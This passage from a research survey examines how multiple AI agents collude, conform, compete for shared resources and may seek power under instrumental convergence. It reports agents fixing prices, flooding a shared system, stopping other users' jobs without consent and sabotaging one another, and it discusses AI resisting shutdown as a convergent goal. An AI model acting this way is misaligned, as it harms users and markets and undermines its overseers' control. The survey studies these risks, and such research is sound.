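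To investigate those reasons, the researchers rewound sessions to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The agents' written plans therefore influence their prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in those plans mentioned price wars, so explicit concern about price wars can explain only part of the result.

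The evidence of retaliation is weaker. Under the prompt that stressed profit, a rival's price cut of 1 was followed by an average cut of about 0.10 by the other agent in the next round. Under the other prompt, the figure was 0.02, barely distinguishable from zero. These results are consistent with mild retaliation, but they come from ordinary play, in which both agents may be following the same trend. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test for retaliation more directly.

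Both sellers in the main experiment ran on GPT-4, so correlated action could also explain the results. But the findings held when the two firms used different pricing agents, so identical models are not essential. They also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided the market between them.

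### With and without a private channel

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, where each had a wholesale cost of 10 and sought its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings.

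The agents therefore did not need messages to match prices, but matching to the penny is consistent with both tacit collusion and copies of a model reasoning alike. If every copy decides it is sensible to match the lowest listing, prices will agree without any threat of retaliation. Anthropic does not report forcing an agent to cut its price or mixing in other companies' models, so its results do not distinguish between the two explanations. When models can send messages, they do use them to collude, as in the price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated vending business.

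In March 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied a similar market in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three sellers, again with a cost of 10, played ten rounds in which the lowest price won the sale. They counted a run as collusive if prices gradually rose or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona.

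Huang and colleagues suggest that persona contributes to collusion, but these numbers are too small to show it. If three collusive runs fell at random among the ten with long-term prompts, all three would land in the same group one time in six. They also call the collusion tacit, although every seller could broadcast a message to the others in each round. There was no version in which the sellers could not communicate, so the high prices may equally have come from agreements.

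### Copies that choose alike

Copies of a model can behave identically even when they have nothing to gain from it. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, multiple agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another trial, the researchers asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

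These agents were clearly not colluding, because nobody benefits from a shared branch name. In a market, identical behaviour like this could look like a cartel. It can also hurt the agents. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Mixing models and giving copies different histories should both reduce this effect. For these reasons, Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its test groups, but still to act more alike than people would.

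### Agreement through influence

Groups can also converge because their members influence one another. This differs from correlated action, in which the agents would have made the same choice alone. An experimenter can tell the two apart by asking each agent for its answer before it sees anyone else's.

Huang and colleagues ran several experiments on conformity, with uneven results. In one, seven agents that gathered popular news and three that checked specialist sources discussed a false story, and another agent gave the final verdict. The verdict was wrong in six of ten runs. The researchers suggest that the last agent conformed to a mistaken majority. But in four of those six runs, more agents had judged the story false than true, so a mistaken majority cannot explain those four errors. The story's prestigious outlets and high view counts are a likelier cause.

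A second experiment gives better evidence of majority pressure. Two groups of agents argued about how to repair a faulty phone, and a moderator with an assigned initial view chose between their plans. When the larger group opposed that view, the moderator switched to the larger group's side in seven of eight runs. In four of those seven, it abandoned the right answer.

In one experiment, a chain of five agents drew up a medical treatment plan. The second agent gave the correct plan, based on clinical guidelines, and the third, which played a biased senior clinician, recommended a worse one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the remaining agents had no information about the clinician's standing. It was wrong in all ten when their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

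Agents can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts known to all members favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups must have failed to share the facts or give them enough weight.

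### Working on a shared task

Cooperation is easiest when the work splits into independent parts. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and had them share a forum and review one another's findings. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code alone. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the lone agents found 21 while generating 6.5 million.

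The large apparent benefit from cooperation mixes the effect of talking with the effect of being free to search anywhere, because about half of the group's finds lay outside the core code to which the lone agents were restricted. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The agents in the group built their own tools and, without being instructed to, specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

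Coordination was much harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some teams were only told to work together, some had prescribed roles, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. These differences hardly mattered. All the games were bad, because they did not run at human speed and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

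The five models Anthropic tried failed in different ways. In teams of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned those that did. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All five models had the same task and tools, so a common objective was not enough to make agents cooperate well.

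## Competition for shared resources

The agents building a fantasy game could all have succeeded together, but when agents draw on the same lake, budget or processor, whatever one uses is no longer available to the rest. Economists call these common-pool resources. Some of them, such as fish stocks, regrow, so the amount taken today also affects how much there will be tomorrow.

Agents that draw on a common pool are rivals, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss, even if their final goals are unrelated. Hostility means acting in order to cause harm, either for its own sake or to get another agent out of the way. A fisherman with a large catch leaves less for his neighbours, but he is hostile only if he is trying to hurt them. An experimenter can test for hostility by giving agents an action whose only effect is to harm another agent, then checking when they use it.

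### A lake with two equilibria

Suppose two agents share a lake that holds at most 12 fish. In each round, each agent asks for either 2 or 5 fish. If together they ask for more than the lake contains, they split the fish equally. Any fish left in the lake then double, up to the limit of 12.

If both agents always take 2 fish, 8 remain and the lake refills to 12. Each agent gets 2 in every round, for a discounted total of 2/(1−γ). If both take 5, 2 fish remain. These double to 4, and the agents empty the lake in the next round by taking 2 each. Each agent's discounted total is 5 + 2γ.

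Both agents being greedy is an equilibrium for any γ below 1. Suppose one agent takes 2 fish in the first round while the other keeps taking 5. The remaining 5 fish double to 10, and the restrained agent can then take 5. Its total is 2 + 5γ, which is less than the 5 + 2γ it would earn by being greedy. Holding back for a second round earns it even less.

Restraint can be an equilibrium too, if a threat backs it. Suppose each agent takes 2 until the other takes 5, and from then on always takes 5. An agent that breaks ranks gets 5 at once and leaves 10 fish, which the two of them finish off in the next round. Restraint is at least as good when

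$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + 5\gamma, \quad\text{which means}\quad \gamma \ge \sqrt{3/5} \approx 0.775$$

The threat is credible, because taking 5 is the best response to an agent that will always take 5.

When γ is above 0.775, the same lake and rules can therefore lead to either restraint or mutual greed. At a γ of 0.9, restraint is worth 20 to each agent, while mutual greed is worth 6.8. Between about 0.69 and 0.775, both agents would be better off with restraint, but the threat is too weak to sustain it.

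Slower regrowth does not necessarily make restraint harder. If the remaining fish grew by half instead of doubling, 8 fish would still become 12. The threshold would fall slightly, to 0.74, because an agent that took more than 2 fish would leave fewer to share in the next round. But if growth were any slower than that, even taking 2 each would eventually empty the lake.

The greedy outcome is widely known as the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 article by Garrett Hardin. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) recounts Elinor Ostrom's finding that human communities can avoid this outcome and sustain shared resources through monitoring, graduated penalties and other forms of self-government.

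### Learners that fight over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a small grid world. Each apple gave a reward of 1 and grew back after a fixed time. The agents could also fire a beam at each other. Hits earned no reward, but two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Each agent learned independently through a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of the usual table of values.

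After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less if apples were plentiful. The reward and the algorithm were the same throughout, so the difference in firing came from scarcity. This hostility was a means to an end, since firing only gained an agent time alone with the apples. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack.

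Patience had the opposite effect from the lake example. Agents with a higher γ attacked more when apples were scarce. These apples grow back on a timer however many the agents take, so a patient agent has nothing to conserve. Attacking takes time now but brings more apples later. Larger networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together. Larger networks cooperated more in this game because hunting together was the harder skill.

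### Language models at the lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on a bigger version of the lake. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double each month, so they can take 10 tons each a month indefinitely. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. In two other games with the same mathematics, the agents are shepherds sharing a pasture or factory owners polluting a river.

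The researchers ran each of 15 models five times in each game. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Many of the others exhausted it in the first month.

The lake could support everyone, so scarcity cannot explain these collapses. Poor reasoning seems to have caused much of the problem. The models did better at fishing than in the other two games, although the arithmetic was identical. When asked on their own how much to harvest, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch also kept the resource alive for longer. Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not discuss it.

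Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the shared resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers took the idea from moral philosophy, where asking "what if everybody did that?" tests whether an act is permissible. But the sentence also gives the agents the result of a calculation they often get wrong, so the improvement may owe little to moral reasoning.

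The agents' goals also affected survival. In another experiment, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Much simpler agents can manage the same fishery if their training rules out free-riding. The learning algorithm in *Kant-Q* (2026) uses a table of values and a discount factor of 0.9, and it learns a single action for all the agents. Each agent caught 120 tons over the year, or exactly 10 a month. Because no agent can take more than the others, the result shows how much catch the lake can support but provides little evidence about how competing agents would behave.

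### When there is not enough for everyone

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) returned to the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the new version, each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round, from its catch or its savings, or it leaves the game permanently. Rehm also varied how many fish the lake could hold. The table gives results from 40 runs in each fishery, with agents that could talk but could not make binding rules.

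| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents need | Fishery lasted 12 rounds | Lasted, and nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 20% | 5% |
| Too small | falls to 28 | 35 | 20% | 0% |

In the smallest fishery, the rules account for most of the failure, because 28 units can feed only four agents. The tight fishery is more informative because its early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortfall. Five agents that saved from the start could all have survived, but they almost never did. The overfishing rate was 60%, compared with 21% in the abundant fishery.

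Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the abundant fishery, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Laws made hardly any difference in the other two fisheries. In the smallest fishery, the agents could have saved the group by expelling a member early. They often proposed expulsion laws but usually voted them down.

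In the smallest fishery, starting the community with 100 units in a shared treasury raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. Letting the models reason at greater length, as a separate change, raised it by the same amount. Ten of the eleven communities that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, whereas all eleven that succeeded with longer reasoning expelled at least one.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues isolated the effect of scarcity more cleanly by changing only how fast the resource refilled. Four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve, each instructed to keep its own supply running. They could not communicate or see what the others had withdrawn. With all three models tested, the agents preserved the reserve when their total demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% above that rate. In the 20% case,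 the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest within five to seven rounds, which reduced the agents' later supply.

Scarcity triggered the overuse, but the agents could have avoided it by cutting their demand. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested agents with γ at 0.95 would sustain the reserve under the same rules. The language models' withdrawals looked more like those calculated for a lower γ, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers. However, the calculation used the exact rules of the environment, while the models could not even see one another's withdrawals, so some of the apparent impatience may be due to a lack of information.

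### When thinking uses up energy

In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli's *The Energy Society* (2026), five agents, each a small language model, start with a store of energy and spend some on every token they generate. A model with 9 billion parameters uses 1.5 times as much energy per token as one with 4 billion. The agents earn energy by answering exam questions. If several answer the same question correctly, they split the reward, so they compete for questions. An agent that runs out of energy stops working unless another agent donates some.

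The researchers compared two instructions, one to maximise the agent's own energy and one to maximise the group's. Under the first, no model donated energy. The three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run, while the two larger ones always ran out of energy, after about 14 and 5 rounds on average. Under the second, the smaller models donated, and donations made up 29% of one model's actions. The larger models stayed active longer, for about 19 and 10 rounds, but two of the smaller ones ran out of energy in some runs.

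Generosity therefore depended on both the instruction and need. When the researchers charged every model the same low price per token, no agent ran out and none donated under either instruction. Halving the number of questions had less effect than one might expect, as the three smaller models still survived every round with the selfish instruction.

In another variant, an agent could spend 10 energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in total, and only with the selfish instruction. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage used energy and earned none, whereas shooting a rival in the apple game left more apples for the shooter. A subtler sign of rivalry was that agents with the selfish instruction more often advised several others to attempt the same question, which would have forced them to split the reward.

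### Crowding and imitation

Agents can also waste effort competing for access to a resource. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times per second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

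Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, but the incentives probably mattered as well. If there is no penalty for making requests and frequent requests improve an agent's chances, even very different agents have reason to flood the system. Similarity would help explain why they all found the same tactic so quickly. Anthropic does not say how many jobs an orderly queue would have accepted, so its figures measure wasted requests but not lost work.

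Overuse can spread even if each agent's strategy stays fixed. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of an online service that slows down for everyone when too many AI assistants use it heavily. They asked three language models to write strategies for three games, one of which involves harvesting a shared stock, with half the strategies meant to be selfish and half meant to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and the attitude, selfish or group-serving, of users whose assistants earned more. In larger groups, the population drifted towards selfish strategies and low total earnings.

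In every round of the harvesting game, an agent that harvests intensively takes twice as much as a restrained agent in the same group. Restraint can spread only if restrained agents often end up together and preserve their stock. This sometimes happens by chance in groups of four, but a group of 64 usually has much the same mix of agents as the whole population. The drift therefore comes from the payoffs and from users copying what succeeds, and would occur even if no model became greedier.

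### One agent per user, or one for everyone

People are starting to send their own agents into shared codebases, calendars and budgets. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether a group of users does better with a team of agents, one for each user, or with a single coordinator that serves them all. They built four environments in which the users' requests compete for a limited resource, and they are releasing three of them as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments, even when their agents could exchange messages. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the environments, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

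| What the users share | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget of tokens for research jobs | 64% | 30% |
| Machines that test code before a release deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's fully booked calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth environment, users placed a group food order or made a group booking, and one user had a particular request. Across the models tested, the coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

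The coordinator and the team used the same model and faced the same shortage, so neither the model nor the shortage alone can explain the gap between them. Splitting the users among several agents means that each agent serves only one person and also starts with only part of the information. The detailed results suggest that missing information and a lack of leadership did more damage than rivalry.

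Under the token budget, many agents did not compete. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. The researchers then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With this change, the Claude teams now beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users.

In the group orders, agents often acted before reading their messages. In at least 94% of completed runs, the user's request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in time in only 47–67%, depending on the model. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the orders without the block.

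At the clinic, an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's routine appointment. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. Letting the agents message each other directly did not help, perhaps because they could already share information through the patients' notes. In the runs available for comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. These told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call.

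The models also differed in how often they interfered with other users' jobs. With the token budget, GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents stopped or cut back these jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its labels against human judgement. Since the shortage and the task were the same, the difference probably comes from the models. The interference may not have been hostile, however. Runs in which it occurred usually achieved more for the group than other runs of the same scenario, so the agents may have been setting priorities that nobody else had set, at the expense of the users whose jobs they stopped or cut back.

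## Why agents with unrelated goals may still become rivals

Agents with unrelated final goals may still compete because they need the same resources to achieve them. A chess program and a weather-forecasting program, for example, could both use more time on a shared processor.

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. If the thesis is right, two agents that want different things may still interfere with each other.

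### The argument and its premises

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off or gives it a different goal, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire space, energy and matter, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it harms in the process. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues more generally that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible.

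Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and avoided the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns without feeling any urge to, because the trouble they would face for not filing would interfere with their other goals. Bostrom also allows for exceptions, some of which arise only when other agents are present. An agent whose goals are visible to others might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises, so that they will make deals with it. Omohundro mentions an agent that adopts a desire to take revenge, even when doing so harms it, to deter attacks.

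The argument that convergence leads to rivalry has four premises:

1. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its goals unchanged and has more resources.
2. Capable agents will recognise this and pursue these things.
3. Resources are limited, so what one agent takes is unavailable to the others.
4. Agents give little or no weight to what others lose.

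If all four hold, agents with unrelated goals will often become rivals. In his statement of the thesis, Bostrom includes only the first two and presents the second as a consequence of the first.

### One outcome or three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the claim about usefulness mathematically. In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a hallway from which the agent can reach outcome B, C or D. Once the agent reaches an outcome, it stays there for ever.

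Suppose an agent must choose between a left door, which leads only to outcome A, and a right door, which lets it then choose between B, C and D. The agent cares only about where it ends up. If the reward for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, and no two rewards are equal, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The agent will therefore choose the right door three times in four. It tends to keep its options open even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

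This requires the agent to give enough weight to future rewards. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the reward the agent collects for ever outweighs any reward it collects on the way. When γ is close to 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards of outcome A and the hallway. If both rewards come from the same distribution, it chooses each door half the time.

Turner and colleagues measure the value of such options with a quantity they call POWER:

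$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and V* is the discounted total reward that the best policy for R would earn from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. POWER therefore measures how well an agent in a given state could do, averaged over the goals it might have.

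If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, outcome A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hallway has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. These values are the same for every γ between 0 and 1, because each outcome is one step from the hallway.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem does not require the rewards to come from a single distribution. If any four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible order, 18 of the 24 orders put the highest reward behind the right door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for sets of lasting outcomes, meaning states or cycles of states in which an agent can remain for ever. If swapping some labels turns a smaller set into part of a larger one, then, whatever the rewards are, at least as many reshufflings of them favour ending up in the larger set as favour the smaller.

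The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the outcomes in the two sets share no states with the remaining outcomes, and that the agent's policy maximises long-run average reward. It covers many environments in which someone can shut the agent down. Designers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, which makes it like outcome A. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. With the same maze and ghosts, most randomly chosen scoring rules make it best to stay alive.

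The action that leads to more POWER is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3. With randomly drawn rewards, the second action is still optimal two times in three, because the more powerful position is usually a detour.

The theorem also covers only a single agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not formally understand when one agent's pursuit of POWER takes it away from other agents. Their result therefore supports the premise about usefulness but does not settle the one about rivalry.

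### When power cannot rank the options

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines choices where it is not clear which option offers more. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first position widens the range of distributions it can bring about in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that position, even if getting there requires some sacrifice or risk.

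Survival roughly fits the weaker pattern, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Money, energy and computing power come closer to the stronger pattern, although Tarsney notes that this is somewhat idealised, since few resources help with every possible end.

Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof uses two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either veto one or favour one. A veto makes the other three outcomes equally likely. Favouring an outcome gives it a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected result for two kinds of agent.

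| Agent | Veto one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent prefers the veto and the second prefers to favour an outcome. An observer therefore has to know something about the agents' goals to predict what each will choose, although instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to allow such predictions without that knowledge.

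Tarsney's main reply is that near-absolute power is an exception, because almost any agent would benefit from being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. The thesis therefore predicts more about agents that have a real chance of gaining such power. He adds that it may predict relatively little in a world of many agents where none can hope for such power and seeking power is risky. The lake and the pricing games are much more like this second case.

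The negative result is less damaging if an observer knows roughly what goals the agents might have. Tarsney requires a ranking to hold for every random way of choosing goals that treats all outcomes alike. An observer who assumed a specific distribution, such as independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, could calculate how likely each choice is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers randomly selected desires and finds that they bias an agent's choices, including towards preserving its desires and leaving less to chance. According to Tarsney, however, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the genuinely convergent goals.

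### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the second premise does not follow from the first. Agents have more than one goal, so they do not always pursue what would be useful to them. The money from a bank robbery would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The example counts equally against the fourth premise, that agents give little weight to what others lose.

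Thorstad mainly disputes the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power until they had permanently disempowered humanity. Rivalry requires much less, since people who would never rob a bank still compete for jobs and houses. His argument therefore gives reason to doubt that agents will go to such extremes, but little reason to expect that they won't compete.

Omohundro argues that competition pushes agents towards behaving as if they were maximising a single measure of value, because other agents can exploit inconsistent preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep spending money to travel in circles without ever being better off. Tarsney assumes agents that maximise in this way, but he is sceptical that optimisation has to produce them. Even if it did, a consistent agent would not have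 to be selfish, since it could include other agents' welfare in what it maximises.

Thorstad also disputes what Turner and colleagues' theorem implies about behaviour. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe simply by offering it. This seems implausible because a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose it, and the argument about shutdown is much weaker too.

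The theorem still holds despite this objection, because it only counts reshuffled reward functions. Whether that count predicts behaviour depends on how different the outcomes are. Another way to count sheep gives an agent almost nothing, whereas more energy or money helps it pursue many goals. The case for resources as a convergent goal is therefore stronger than an argument that only counts states.

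A further objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on reshuffled versions of them. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Someone with those values swapped would be a robber, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Training does not assign goals at random either, so most trained agents might accept shutdown even if most reshuffled goals favour avoiding it.

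Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to power-seeking in itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so agents might still favour power on balance. But developers know something about the agents they train and can try to instil this aversion.

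Whether they succeed is an empirical question. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent learned to pursue a useful resource for its own sake. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems and that language models understand human instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act during a long task, and the three Claude copies that sabotaged one another would probably have given sensible answers too.

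### Optimal policies and trained ones

Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe. They acknowledge that agents trained on complicated tasks rarely have optimal policies, and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of its environment.

This gap can even reverse which position offers more choice. Some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win. In a more formal example from Turner and colleagues, half of the actions in one position lead to one outcome and half to another. A second position can lead to three outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The second position formally has more POWER, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the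 two rare actions, so in practice it has more choice in the first.

The researchers respond with a version of POWER that uses the policies an agent can find. They also expect their main conclusions to extend to trained agents, since training is meant to bring policies closer to optimal, but they have not proved this.

Trained agents sometimes pursue instrumental goals, as when Leibo and colleagues' agents shot rivals to get more apples. Larger networks did so more, which fits the idea that more capable learners discover more of what is useful. But both agents were rewarded for collecting the same apples, and they had practised for millions of steps. A proper test of the thesis would need agents with different goals, in circumstances they had not practised. For the instrumental goal of survival, experiments in which language models face shutdown come closer to such a test.

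### Two agents on a grid

Even if agents seek power, one agent can gain it without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict becomes possible when they want different toppings and stop deferring.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents to study when this happens. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents an AI that learns much faster. H first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while A moves at random. The researchers then freeze H's policies and train A to find the best response to each one. Finally, they calculate each agent's POWER in every state:

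$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_H^{\pi_H}(s,\gamma \mid \pi_A) - R_H(s)\big]$$

$$\text{POWER}_A(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_A^{\pi_A}(s,\gamma \mid \pi_H) - R_A(s)\big]$$

Here, V_H is the total discounted reward that H earns with its frozen policy π_H while A follows π_A, and V_A is what A earns with its best response. The averages are taken over pairs of reward functions, which the researchers can make identical, unrelated or something in between.

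The smallest environment is a three-by-three grid. The two agents can each stand on any of the nine cells, even the same one, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each joint state has its own randomly drawn reward for each agent.

When the agents had identical reward functions, they also had identical POWER in every state, because they always received the same reward at the same time. H had slightly more POWER when A stood in the centre and H in a corner (0.921) than when H stood in the centre and A in a corner (0.914), presumably because A had adapted to H and could pursue their common goal more effectively.

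When the agents' reward functions were unrelated, H still had more POWER in the centre, but now had less when A was there too. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. But A's POWER hardly depended on where H stood, apparently because A could exploit H's fixed policy almost perfectly.

Harris and Suo also mixed the two conditions, giving the agents identical reward functions with some probability and unrelated ones otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER was negative until that probability reached about 0.2. In this small world, the agents therefore needed some common interest to avoid being opposed on average.

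The agents can get in each other's way even though they can walk through each other, because each agent's reward depends on where both of them stand. H might do best with itself in one corner and A in another, while A does best with a different arrangement. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the other's position would not have mattered, and their POWER would have been uncorrelated. The goals are unrelated only in the statistical sense that knowing one reward function gives no information about the other. Both goals still concern the same two positions, much as the chess program and the weather program depend on the same processor.

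### When the agents cannot share a cell

Harris and Suo repeated the experiment in a maze of 31 cells, again with unrelated reward functions. The agents could share a cell in one version but not in the other. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

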